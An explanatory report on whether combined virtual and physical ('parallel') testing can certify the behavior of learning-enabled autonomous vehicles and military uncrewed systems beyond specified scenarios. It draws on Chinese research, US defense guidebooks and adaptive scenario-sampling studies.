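# Whether combined virtual and real testing can certify behavior beyond specified scenarios

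## What would it mean to certify behavior beyond specified scenarios?

Virtual-real testing evaluates vehicles, weapons and other machines using simulated and physical elements that run together or exchange results. For example, a real car on an empty track may brake for a simulated pedestrian. Engineers use the method on learning-enabled systems, which have at least one function learned from data rather than programmed as rules. Because such systems encounter more situations than anyone can list, Chinese researchers and military testers propose a form of the method called parallel testing, which uses results from both simulated and physical tests to correct the model and generate the next tests. They hope to find behavior nobody listed in advance before the system enters service. Whether this testing could also support a certificate depends on what the certificate guarantees.

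Certification is an authority's decision, based on stated evidence, that a system meets a requirement within a stated operational domain. This domain is the set of conditions in which someone declares the system fit to operate, such as certain roads, certain weather, and speeds up to some limit.

A hypothetical uncrewed ground vehicle carries supplies between two army posts. It drives on unpaved roads by day and night at up to 40 km/h, shares them with civilians, and relies on a learned camera system to recognize people and obstacles. The army requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 missions. A mission is one supply run, and a dangerous failure is a collision with a person, a building or another vehicle. An authority that certifies this vehicle makes a claim about all its future runs under these conditions, and nearly all of them will differ in some detail from every test.

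### Why a written list used to be enough

In that sense, all certification extends beyond the tested conditions. Military test and evaluation traditionally compares a system with its written requirements. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force founded its Test Center in 1951 partly to standardize that work and partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps. A test team takes the required speeds, loads and temperatures, runs the system at chosen points, and checks the results against the required values.

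Testers don't try a vehicle at every speed, because physics lets them predict how it will behave at the speeds they skip. Suppose a truck with locked wheels stops in 9 meters from 40 km/h on a dry road. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the team can expect about 14 meters from 50 km/h, and they can check whether the rule holds with one more trial at 60 km/h. Testers can also leave some situations to a human driver, who sees the conditions and adjusts. Tests of the truck therefore need not establish that someone will slow down for a flock of sheep.

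A learned function that does the driver's work weakens both supports, a problem that ordinary rule-based software does not pose. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, rule-based AI as "just software", open to standard software testing. But a machine-learning model for computer vision may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of them with no plain meaning in terms of inputs and outputs. Its output can change sharply after a small change in input, and it depends in complicated ways on the training data. The guidebook concludes that these properties undermine the ability to generalize from particular tests.

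The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle's vision system that appears to recognize stop signs but has actually learned to stop for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The system would pass any number of tests with ordinary stop signs. No law comparable to the one for braking distance would let a tester infer from those passes that the vehicle would also stop for an awning of the same red.

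Statistical inference can still support certification when nobody understands the mechanism. If testers sample cases as they will occur in actual use, a long run of successes is some evidence that the next case will succeed. This support is weaker than that from physics, requires many more tests, and fails when the sample is unrepresentative.

*Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes function, performance and intelligence testing. Function testing checks whether a component gives the required output under one stated condition, such as whether a laser scanner returns more than three points from a one-meter-square object 200 meters away. Performance testing checks the same over a stated range of conditions. Intelligence testing checks whether the vehicle perceives, plans and acts reasonably in broad driving situations.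 Chen, Li and colleagues consider scenarios specified by human experts neither an efficient nor a reliable basis for intelligence testing.

### Simulated and physical elements in one test

Virtual-real testing is one response to the shortage of test cases. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) arranges the main forms by how much of the test is physical, from pure simulation to live trials in which everything is real. In pure simulation, the supply vehicle's software drives a modeled vehicle through a modeled landscape. Hardware-in-the-loop testing puts the real electronic control unit into that simulation, which can expose timing and circuit faults. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing runs the whole vehicle over real ground while a computer feeds it synchronized virtual traffic. Scenario-in-the-loop testing, which the survey describes as still at an early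 stage, adds physical props such as pedestrian dummies.

Armed forces describe much the same range as live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real equipment in a real place, virtual means a simulated setting, often with people at the controls, and constructive means modeled forces in a synthetic environment. The Department of Defense advises testers to begin with mostly constructive elements and add the others as the system matures. Cost is one reason to mix them. Tang and colleagues report that Antkiewicz and colleagues compared simulated, mixed and real tests on two tasks, following a car and meeting a pedestrian. The real tests were the most realistic but also the most expensive and the hardest to control or scale up, and the mixed tests fell in between.

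All these forms need scenarios, which are descriptions of situations in which the system is tested. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out the levels of detail at which engineers write them. For the supply vehicle, a functional scenario is a sentence such as "a person steps into the road ahead." An abstract scenario puts that sentence into computer-readable form. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as a vehicle speed of 10 to 40 km/h, a distance of 5 to 60 meters and a sun height of 0 to 70 degrees. A concrete scenario, the only kind that can be run, fixes every value, for example at 30 km/h, 22 meters and 8 degrees.

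The scenario space is everything that the chosen parameters and ranges can express. It is easy to confuse with the operational domain, which is the part of the world that the scenario space describes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) says that to test a whole system in operation, engineers need parameters for the system, its environment, its tasks and its expected behavior. Expected behavior is perhaps the least obvious of these, but the computer running the scenarios needs a rule for deciding which ones ended badly.

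Unexpected behavior can occur even in a scenario that testers have specified. Emergent behavior arises from the interaction of parts or agents, and no designer specified it for any of them. For example, two supply vehicles that each yield to oncoming traffic might meet in a narrow cutting and wait for each other indefinitely. Testers could have listed every parameter of that meeting without anyone anticipating the deadlock. A simulation with several vehicles can reveal such behavior, which is a strength of the method.

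### Finding a failure, estimating a rate, certifying a limit

Falsification is the deliberate search for a case in which the system fails. One such case is enough to prove a failure, and a good search is far more likely to find one than ordinary testing. A simple model that Zhao and colleagues adapt from software research illustrates the advantage. Suppose the supply vehicle has a single defect, which causes a dangerous failure once in 2,000 missions, five times the permitted rate. After 200 ordinary missions, the chance that the defect is still undetected is (1 − 1/2,000)^200, or about 90%. Now suppose a search concentrates on difficult light and steep slopes, so that one test in 50 triggers the defect. After 200 of these tests, the chance falls to (1 − 1/50)^200, or under 2%.

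Zhao and colleagues show that a search that divides its tests evenly among many logical scenarios can do worse than ordinary driving if the defect is in a common scenario. With 100 logical scenarios, each gets 1% of the tests, even if one of them makes up a tenth of actual use.

When a search finds no defects, or stops finding them, the tester can conclude that no serious defect remains only by knowing how often the search would hit the kind of defect that might remain. The figure of one in 50 applies to a defect that somebody has already imagined. For a defect outside the region searched, the figure is zero, so 200,000 tests that find nothing are no better evidence against it than 200.

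A long list of repaired failures is not much better evidence. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Adams of large IBM programs, in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Suppose engineers find 40 defects in the supply vehicle, each of which would cause one failure in a million missions, and repair them all without adding new ones. If they miss a defect that causes one failure in 2,000 missions, the repairs lower the failure rate only from 5.4 to 5.0 per 10,000 missions, which is still five times the limit of 1 per 10,000.

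Estimating a rate requires something that the search does without: the operational distribution, or how often each situation occurs in actual use. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the situations in real operation, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of failure in each, the overall rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Suppose the vehicle fails in one of every 100 river crossings and one of every 100 crowded markets. If one mission in 1,000 includes a river crossing, rivers contribute one failure in 100,000 missions, which is well within the limit. If one mission in ten passes through a market, markets contribute one failure in 1,000 missions, which is ten times the limit. The risks differ even though the test results are identical, because missions include markets more often than river crossings. Coverage measures record how much of the scenario space the tests have visited, but they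 don't show how often each scenario occurs in missions. Zhao and colleagues point out that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage.

The failure limit also depends on whether failures are counted per mission or per encounter. If each mission includes 50 encounters with people or traffic, and failures in them are independent, a limit of one failure in 10,000 missions becomes about one in 500,000 encounters. A team that tests single encounters and reports a failure rate "per scenario" may be much further from meeting the requirement than it appears.

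Certification requires more than an estimate of the failure rate, because an estimate can be low by luck. Suppose the vehicle completes 1,000 representative missions without a dangerous failure, so the observed rate is zero. A vehicle that fails once in 1,000 missions, ten times the allowed rate, would pass the same trial about 37% of the time. To guard against such luck, an authority has to demand evidence that would be improbable if the true rate were at or above the limit. For this vehicle, that means about 30,000 representative missions without failure at the usual 95% confidence. Searching for failures cannot replace this evidence, because the search gains its speed by departing from the operational distribution, and the certificate is a statement about that distribution. A tester can sometimes correct for the departure by weighting the results, but only if the weights are known.

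The Department of Defense separates discovery from certification in its advice. It recommends experiments that expose autonomous systems to unusual cases, calls them a process of discovery, and says this experimentation is "not about certification or evaluating knowns". Researchers face the same tension when they generate scenarios automatically. Chen and colleagues identify two goals, reaching the hard cases quickly and covering as many cases as possible, and in 2023 they called the balance between them unsolved.

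### Three senses of "beyond specified scenarios"

Behavior "beyond specified scenarios" sometimes means behavior under combinations of parameters that the model already has but that nobody wrote down as a test. The difficulty is mostly the number of combinations. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion, which would take a simulator more than 300 years at one per second, and the Department of Defense puts the possible conditions for an autonomous system at billions to trillions. Tang and colleagues describe combinatorial designs that reduce the number of tests by guaranteeing, for instance, only that every pair of parameter values occurs together at least once. In the ten-parameter example, that takes a few hundred tests. These tests may still miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, wet clay and a child on a bicycle are all present. But a failure rate can be estimated from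 a sample of combinations, just as an opinion poll surveys a sample of voters. A certificate that covers unlisted combinations is therefore at least conceivable, given the operational distribution and a simulator that can be trusted.

The phrase can also refer to factors that the model leaves out. Suppose the designers of the supply vehicle's simulator included rain, dust and sun height but never thought of a villager carrying a sheet of corrugated roofing, which the camera system mistakes for part of a wall. The simulator will never produce this case, however long it runs or however well it searches, because no parameter represents the sheet. In the formula above, the real road has a term that the tester's sum lacks. Such factors are called unknown unknowns, meaning situations or causes of failure that nobody has identified and that therefore have no tests. A live trial can reveal one because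 a real road is not limited to the factors in the model. Engineers can then add the factor to the model as an ordinary parameter. This step is much of the appeal of alternating between virtual and real testing, but it does not show how many such factors remain.

Finally, the phrase can refer to changes after the test. A system that keeps learning in service may come to behave differently from the one that passed. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces in general, and warns that test results for such a system are only a snapshot. The group can also change, when a new type of vehicle joins the convoy and the vehicles no longer follow compatible habits of yielding. An opponent can make a rare situation common, even if the vehicle has not changed. Once somebody notices that the supply vehicle misreads a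 person behind a metal sheet, a case that would have occurred by chance once in a million missions can occur on every one. The tester may already have listed that case, but can no longer treat it as negligible because it is rare.

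## What do Chinese researchers and military testers claim?

Chinese researchers mainly claim that parallel testing will find failures sooner. They also want to use it to assess how capable a system is, and some want to train the system in the same loop. The abstracts of the main publications do not claim that the method can certify behavior nobody specified. Most of the military papers present designs for test facilities rather than results from them.

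### A loop that generates its own tests

*Parallel testing of vehicle intelligence via virtual-real interaction* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known version of the idea, a "self-driven closed-loop" system that runs more challenging tests to speed up the evaluation and development of autonomous vehicles. Its 15 authors include researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and more than 250 later publications cite it.

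One of them, Fei-Yue Wang, had earlier developed the "parallel" approach for managing complex systems such as traffic. He calls it ACP, for artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution. Engineers build an artificial counterpart of a real system, experiment on it, and then run the two side by side, using each to correct the other. The author note to *Parallel Internet of Vehicles*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, lists Fei-Yue Wang as director of both a state laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Automation and a center for military computational experiments and parallel systems at the National University of Defense Technology. The second post shows military interest in the approach, but not that anyone has used it to test a particular weapon.

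For the hypothetical supply vehicle, one round of the loop might run as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Engineers record ordinary drives between the two posts and use the recordings to build a simulation of the vehicle, the road and the traffic.
2. The simulator runs 5,000 variations of a meeting with a pedestrian and ranks them by how close the vehicle came to a collision.
3. The team repeats 20 of the closest cases on a track, with the real vehicle on real ground and a simulated pedestrian.
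4. On wet clay, the simulated vehicle had stopped two meters short of the pedestrian, but the real one stops a meter too late. The engineers lower the friction in the model until it reproduces the real stop.
5. The simulator reruns all 5,000 variations with the corrected friction, and 60 that used to end safely now end in a collision. The next tests start from these 60 cases and vary them.

Nobody had listed those 60 cases as dangerous. The team learned one fact about wet clay on the track, then used the simulator to work out its effects in thousands of situations they never drove. They would have missed the cases with only the original simulation and needed far longer to find them with only the track.

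Even in a "self-driven" loop, people choose what to measure. If engineers compare stopping distances but not the camera system's output, they will correct the friction and leave any error in the camera model. Like any search for failures, the loop does not produce a failure rate per mission. Li and colleagues claim only that it makes tests harder and progress faster.

The loop also needs simulated road users that behave plausibly. A test reveals little if its pedestrians dive under the wheels, which makes collisions unavoidable, or always wait, which prevents them. Chen and colleagues, whose survey comes from the same circle of researchers, describe attempts to learn how human drivers behave from recorded traffic and to turn everyday camera images into rare scenes. They cite the experience of two American companies, Waymo and Nvidia, as evidence that virtual tests can expose real weaknesses.

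*VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a more recent civil platform that combines more than ten types of virtual and physical elements, including vehicles, pedestrians and roadside equipment. Its designers fault earlier virtual-real testing for using too few types of element, covering too narrow a range of tests and relying on fixed measures of performance. To find faults faster, they use adversarial testing, in which other road users try to provoke a mistake, and "parallel deduction." "Deduction" here probably translates *tuiyan*, which means playing a situation forward to see where it leads, and which Chinese military planners also use for war games. From one moment on the track, a computer could play out a hundred continuations and pick the worst for the next trial.

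### Testing as part of training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make learning from test failures part of the testing method in *An Intelligent Architecture for Cognitive Autonomous Driving Based on Parallel Testing*. Two of them, Xiao Wang and Long Chen, also worked on the 2019 article. They regard present automated driving as mostly driver assistance, which perceives and reacts passively, while a human driver explores and pursues goals. They therefore propose a common space for training, testing and evaluating a vehicle's "cognitive" abilities, such as understanding a scene, reasoning about it and planning actively. They expect the framework to offer a feasible route to such vehicles, which is a forecast rather than a measured gain.

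This is sensible for development, but it complicates certification. Suppose the supply vehicle fails 30 of 1,000 generated tests. Engineers retrain it on those failures, and it then passes all 1,000. The perfect score shows mainly that the vehicle has learned to pass these tests, perhaps by learning the particular pedestrians and backgrounds in them. If it then fails 12 of 1,000 fresh tests from the same generator, the best estimate of its failure rate on such tests is 1.2%, and the earlier 0% should be disregarded.

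An authority would therefore need tests that were never used in training. When test results are used to retrain the vehicle, someone has to withhold those tests from the developers. Each retraining also creates a new version of the vehicle, so a long test record may mostly cover earlier versions.

### Parallel battlefields

The military version adds an opponent. *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing uncrewed systems throughout their service life on linked physical, virtual and cognitive battlefields. The physical battlefield contains real machines and terrain, and the virtual one simulates them.

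The cognitive battlefield is harder to picture. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses a related term, the "cognitive domain", for the emotions, perceptions, beliefs, values and reasoning that shape decisions, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) study of procurement notices. If Liu and colleagues mean something similar, a test on the cognitive battlefield might check whether the supply vehicle mistakes a decoy for a friendly truck and what its commander then concludes.

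In their architecture, a detailed mapping keeps the physical and virtual battlefields in agreement. Red and blue forces fight simulated engagements, and testers use the outcomes to improve the models. Methods for transferring learned behavior from simulation to reality then prepare the system for the physical battlefield, where testers assess it on several dimensions and analyze how much confidence the results deserve. Liu and colleagues also want to integrate testing with warfare, which suggests that data from operations would feed back into this process.

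An adaptive opponent can find some failures far sooner than random variation would. Unlike a pedestrian, a simulated blue force could probe the supply vehicle for weaknesses and learn, for instance, that a camouflage net across an open road makes the vehicle turn back. But the blue force can only use the moves that the simulator allows, and a weak opponent will make a mediocre system look good.

*Method for Testing and Evaluating Intelligence Level of Virtual Forces* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second of these problems by grading virtual forces on a nine-level scale. The grade depends on how well the forces complete their tasks and how effective, adaptable and efficient their cognition is. The paper applies the method in a case study. A virtual opponent with a high grade would be more useful for finding failures, but the grade would not show how often a real enemy would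 use the tactics that exposed them.

Some of this work grew out of army training. Dong, Guo and Wang had already proposed training army units in exercises with a real, a semi-physical and a virtual layer, in *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training*. They worked at the Academy of Army Armored Force in Beijing, and two of them later worked with Liu on parallel battlefields.

Training is also where open sources show the PLA connecting real and virtual equipment in practice. According to Halldale's *China Links Virtual and Real Fighter Training* (2026), pilots on the ground now control virtual J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters that join real pilots in the air during exercises. So the technical link exists, at least for crewed aircraft. But an exercise succeeds if the pilots learn from it, even if a virtual fighter turns a little more tightly than a real one could, while the same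 error could decide whether a weapon passes an acceptance test. This difference matters for plans to use a single air-defense battlefield for research, combat, testing and training, such as those in *Research on Construction Method of Digital-Intelligent Parallel Battlefield*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, most of them at the Air Force Engineering University.

### Facilities, models and data

A working loop also needs a test environment. In *Design of Intelligent System Test Environment Architecture Based on Data Evolution* (2025), Du, Deng and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences consider what such an environment must provide for intelligent systems, then design one around the data it accumulates so that it can evolve with the technology. They want it to support adversarial play and learning while remaining controllable.

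These aims can conflict. If testers evaluate one vehicle in March and a rival in June, after the environment has learned to generate harder problems, the scores are not comparable. Testers would have to keep the March version or test both vehicles in the June one.

Combined testing also requires evidence that the model can be trusted. In *Digital Application of Equipment System Test and Evaluation Based on Digital Twin*, Dang, Yu and Yang (2024) combine parallel experiments with a digital twin, a computer model of a particular object that is updated with data from that object. Using a satellite as their example, they check the confidence and reliability of its model in two typical test scenarios. They intend the results to support the design and evaluation of later missions in orbit.

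The method suits satellites unusually well because testers can rarely recover one for another trial, and the laws of orbital motion let them extrapolate from a few observations, as the braking law does for a truck. For a learned camera system, agreement between model and reality in two typical scenarios would be weak evidence about a third, and even weaker evidence about an atypical one.

The results are also difficult to analyze. In *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, Jin and Bao (2026) consider established methods poorly suited to the data from military intelligent systems and to the new questions testers want to answer. In a conventional trial, an analyst may compare a table of miss distances with the required value. A trial of several cooperating machines produces video, sensor readings, messages and decisions, and the analyst also wants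 to know why one machine chose a particular route.

Jin and Bao propose a system that combines large language models with causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what. Suppose the supply vehicle fails mostly at dusk. Low light may impair the camera system, or markets may be most crowded at that hour. An analyst has to separate these explanations to know what the engineers should repair and which tests to run next. Jin and Bao consider their approach feasible but also discuss its difficulties. They submitted the article in January 2024, more than two years before it appeared, so their assessment of language models concerns an early stage of that technology. Any model can misinterpret a test log, so the tester would have to validate the model as well as the vehicle.

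Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Digital Testing and Evaluation*, place such efforts in a longer history. They describe digital testing as a new paradigm and examine the challenges of moving from physical to "intelligent" testing. They expect further development in areas including theory, trained staff, standards and industrial use, so by their account the field still has basic work to do.

### How far the claims go

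The table shows what each of the main works contributes, according to its abstract, and what its authors want the contribution to do.

| Work | Contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Description of a testing system | Expose failures and speed up evaluation |
| *VP-AutoTest* | Test platform | Expose faults faster |
| Wang and colleagues, on cognitive driving | Framework | Train and assess vehicles |
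| Liu and colleagues, on parallel battlefields | Architecture and feasibility analysis | Assess and upgrade uncrewed systems |
| Dang and colleagues | Design, with a model check in two scenarios | Assess a satellite and its model |
| Sun and Zheng | Review | Guide the development of digital testing |
| Du and colleagues | Architecture | Guide the building of test environments |
| Jin and Bao | Architecture for data analysis | Assess military systems |

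None of the military abstracts in the table reports a live trial of a learning-enabled weapon. Liu and colleagues write that their architecture effectively met the requirements for repeated evaluation and upgrading, but a feasibility analysis can only show that a facility could be worth building. *Research on Integration of Virtual-real Hybrid Simulation Experiment Environment for Unmanned Swarm* comes closer to a practical result. It reports that the environment supported an experiment in which drones searched an area together, and concludes that the method of building it was feasible. This is evidence that the equipment can work together, but it doesn't show that tests using the equipment find the failures that matter.

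Some Chinese testers want virtual evidence to count toward official decisions. Liu and colleagues aim to improve what their English abstract calls "test and identification," probably a translation of *shiyan jianding*, the Chinese term for military testing and official appraisal. In *Design and Implementation of a Joint Simulation Test Platform Based on LVC*, Xue and Pan, who work for a company that tests drones, call testing and appraisal the last hurdle before an uncrewed system reaches the market or the battlefield. They write that virtual experiments can make up for the shortcomings of physical ones.

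That holds for tests too dangerous or expensive to run physically, but not for physical facts that nobody has measured, such as the friction of wet clay in the example above, because the simulator needs those facts as inputs.

### Emergent behavior and Chinese doubts

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) at the Air Force Engineering University write in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* that uncrewed swarms coordinate autonomously, fight intelligently and show "capability emergence." They consider swarms far beyond the scope of traditional combat-system testing because of these features.

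The phrase "capability emergence" implies that emergence is desirable, since swarms are useful for doing what no single drone can. A tester therefore has to measure useful emergent behavior and search for the harmful kind, and the same interaction rules may produce both. For example, a rule that lets drones close a gap in a search line could also draw them all toward one decoy.

Other Chinese experts doubt that anyone can test such systems completely. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, another CSET study, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and defense industry engineers and researchers wrote another 16. Some experts conclude that a full evaluation of autonomous weapons is impossible because future wars will be too complex and uncertain to test every scenario.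 Others complain that tests are expensive and sometimes unsafe, that standards are missing, and that nobody has a good way to measure how intelligent a system is. Several worry that neural networks make weapons less predictable, and one warning links poor predictability to accidents and mistakes.

Some experts in Bresnick's sample recommend parallel systems as a remedy for scarce data, since developers could use them to tune algorithms for unfamiliar environments. But the scarcity affects the loop too. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and the experts note that some of its military data comes from exercises that lack the scale and intensity of combat. Peacetime physical trials can make a simulation a better model of peacetime trials, but they can't show how often an enemy would jam the supply vehicle's radio or block its road. How often each situation would arise in actual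 use would therefore remain a guess, however well the loop ran.

Qian, Wang and Lu of the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute find in *Thoughts and Explorations on the Construction of Digital Parallel Battlefield* that work on digital parallel battlefields is scattered, costly and hard to share. If each institute builds its own, a failure that one discovers may never be added to the others' tests. *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation* calls for a national verification platform for uncrewed systems and describes research on AI security in cooperating groups of these systems as still in its infancy.

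Bresnick's evidence also has weaknesses. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he counts recommendations for future work as signs of present shortcomings. This is reasonable, but it may overstate the problem, since researchers everywhere recommend more research. His sample also ends in 2022, before most of the architectures in the table appeared. They address several of the complaints, especially the lack of dedicated test environments, but a published design does not show that anyone has built the system it describes.

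### What open sources cannot show

Procurement notices record what the PLA asked companies to deliver. Probasco and her colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Most had relatively small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. The team interprets this as a sign of experimentation, prototyping and rapid iteration.

Six months is little time to certify a system by physical trials alone. The supply vehicle would have to make about 165 runs a day to complete its 30,000 failure-free missions. But the notices don't show that the PLA accepts weapons after six months of testing. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among them, and a short contract for a prototype may come years before an acceptance test. They also left most notices about robotics and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so their findings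 provide little evidence about the machines for which Liu and colleagues designed the parallel battlefields.

Classified notices are missing, and the journals have similar gaps. Bresnick points out that even authors inside the PLA may not know about its latest work, that those who do are unlikely to discuss it publicly, and that censorship may remove articles or keep authors from writing them. A military is probably especially unlikely to publish a weapon's test failures.

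The PLA may therefore have a working loop whose results it keeps secret, or it may have little more than separate simulators and published plans. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many live trials led to corrections in the models, which failures the loop revealed that ordinary testing had missed, and whether an appraisal authority has ever accepted simulated missions in place of real ones.

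## How does adaptive testing search for failures nobody wrote down?

The abstracts of the military papers give little detail on how a testing loop would choose its next test. Civil researchers have published working algorithms, and *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in enough detail to analyze. The team, at Tsinghua University, includes Li Li, the first author of the 2019 article on parallel testing. The algorithm runs entirely in simulation, so it searches for hard cases but omits the part of the loop that corrects the simulator against track tests.

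### Two loops

Ge and colleagues treat each concrete scenario as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, so three parameters would form a box. Their parameters describe only how the surrounding drivers behave. One standard formula, with five parameters such as preferred speed and time gap, models how a driver follows the car ahead. Another, with two parameters including "politeness," models lane changes.

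A scenario counts as critical if the tested vehicle comes within a set number of seconds of a collision or has to brake too hard. The vehicle starts with a maximum score S and loses a point for each critical scenario:

Score = S − number of critical scenarios found

The outer loop searches for the lowest value of this score. In each round it generates a batch of new points, tests the vehicle at them, and updates an estimate of where the critical scenarios lie, which guides the next round.

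The inner loop adjusts the positions of the new points before the simulator runs them. It draws a sphere around each point to mark the region its result represents. Spheres from earlier rounds stay fixed. New ones move as if their neighbors were pushing them away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, until they settle in the gaps. Points with critical results get smaller spheres and push more weakly, so later tests land closer to them. In one experiment, the radius was 0.04 around critical points and 0.06 around the others.

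The coverage rate is the volume inside the spheres divided by the volume of the whole space. Testing stops when this rate reaches a threshold the testers chose in advance. The rule doesn't depend on how many critical scenarios the latest round found, so a search could stop while every round was still finding dozens.

### What the search found

In the simulated test, the tested vehicle drives among five others on a two-lane, one-way road and has to follow the car ahead safely while another car cuts in. The tested vehicle contains no learned function. It brakes as hard as it can when the gap ahead is smaller than a set distance, between 6 and 12 meters, and otherwise accelerates as hard as it can up to its top speed.

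Ge and colleagues compared their adaptive search with random sampling and with quasi-random sampling, which uses a formula to spread points evenly. The comparison used 200 new scenarios per round and a maximum score of 4,000. By the time the adaptive search had covered nearly the whole space, it had found many more critical scenarios than either alternative. Quasi-random sampling covered the space very well but was slow to find critical scenarios. A version of the algorithm with equal spheres filled the space sooner than the full version but found fewer critical scenarios.

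The gain therefore comes at least partly from testing again near known failures. This is a sensible way to map a weakness, but it inflates the count of critical scenarios, because hundreds of them may share one cause, such as the vehicle braking too late whenever a car cuts in very close. It may even make a different defect, far from the known failures, harder to find, because fewer tests are run there.

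The score also depends on how the team searches. Suppose two teams each run 4,000 scenarios on the same supply vehicle. One samples at random, finds 100 critical scenarios and reports a score of 3,900. The other searches adaptively, finds 400 and reports 3,600.

Ge and colleagues deliberately don't estimate a failure rate because, they argue, a vehicle can look intelligent enough on average while failing every time in some rare kind of scenario. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) also uses each tested scenario to represent similar ones, but it accounts for how often scenarios occur, as estimated from recorded traffic, so its result is a crash probability. An adaptive search could estimate such a probability only through importance sampling, which corrects for testing dangerous situations more often than they occur.

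### Does one result stand for its neighbors?

The coverage rate depends entirely on the spheres. In the experiment, the surrounding drivers keep a time gap of 0.05 to 2 seconds. If each parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a sphere radius of 0.06 means that a pass with a one-second gap also counts as a pass for gaps between about 0.88 and 1.12 seconds. That assumption is mostly harmless for a vehicle with one braking rule.

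Assuming that a pass covers nearby scenarios is less safe for the supply vehicle's learned camera system. Sun height in its scenarios runs from 0 to 70 degrees, so a pass at 10 degrees would cover everything from about 6 to 14. Suppose glare hides pedestrians only between 7 and 8 degrees. The failure then lies in a region that the algorithm counts as tested, and the inner loop pushes later tests away from it. The algorithm also draws a larger sphere around a pass than around a failure, with more than three times the volume in three dimensions, whereas a cautious tester might prefer the larger sphere around the failure.

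Learned systems sometimes change their behavior this abruptly. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which slightly changing some of an image's pixels made a neural network misclassify it. Attackers usually design such changes, so we can infer little from them about how often ordinary scenes cause the same error.

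*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested seven driving programs, six of them learned, on ordinary scenes in the simulator CARLA, varying one factor at a time. Some of the results support the neighborhood assumption. When two parked cars narrowed the road, a learned program called TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs at impassable widths, and its decision changed at about 2.8 meters. Away from that boundary, its behavior at one width predicted its behavior at nearby widths fairly well.

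Other results contradict it. In another series, a vending machine and two waste bins stood at the edge of an open road and intruded further into the lane with each variant. TFv6 did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including runs in which nothing was in the lane. It drove past in every run only when the intrusion was deepest. A tester who tried that variant first would have wrongly expected the seemingly easier ones to go well.

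Bulat and colleagues also placed 14 objects, one at a time, half a meter into the lane, with about 8 meters left free. TFv6 drove past 12 in every run, but it did not pass the vending machine or the plastic chair in two of three runs each. Three runs per object is a small sample. Still, object types have no natural scale, so a sphere cannot define which objects are neighbors of a plastic chair.

Repeating a test at the same point in the search space may not give the same result. One CARLA scenario produced driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 in repeated runs with the same settings. But the runs were identical until a collision, so a search that checked only for collisions would have gotten the same result each time.

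Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, state the assumptions behind such testing more generally. Testers assume that an autopilot is "rational," meaning that if it passes a hard test, it would also pass easier ones. They also assume that it is "determinate," meaning that if it completes a maneuver from one state, it would also complete it from every intermediate state along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots that Li and colleagues tested lacked these properties. The researchers conclude that testing cannot currently give strong enough guarantees, and they recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. On this view, how much assurance a covered region provides depends as much on the vehicle as on the search.

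### How coverage shrinks as parameters multiply

Suppose the neighborhood assumption holds and one test represents a tenth of each parameter's range. Covering three parameters then takes 10³ (1,000) tests. Covering ten takes 10 billion, as in the earlier example, so a million tests cover only 0.01% of the space. If behavior is less smooth and a test represents only a twentieth of each range, covering ten parameters takes about 10 trillion tests.

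Covering the space takes more spheres than cubes of the same width. A sphere one tenth as wide as the range fills 52% of the cube around it in three dimensions but only about 0.25% in ten, so covering the ten-dimensional space would take at least 4 trillion spheres.

Ge and colleagues demonstrate their inner loop with three parameters. Filling that space takes at least 1,100 spheres of radius 0.06, which a search of a few thousand scenarios can manage. Filling the seven-parameter space of a single surrounding driver would take at least 76 million. They therefore show near-complete coverage only for a small space, and they acknowledge that no method yet covers a high-dimensional space well. Their algorithm helps by running more tests where failures seem likely, but it has to find a first failure before it can concentrate on the area around it.

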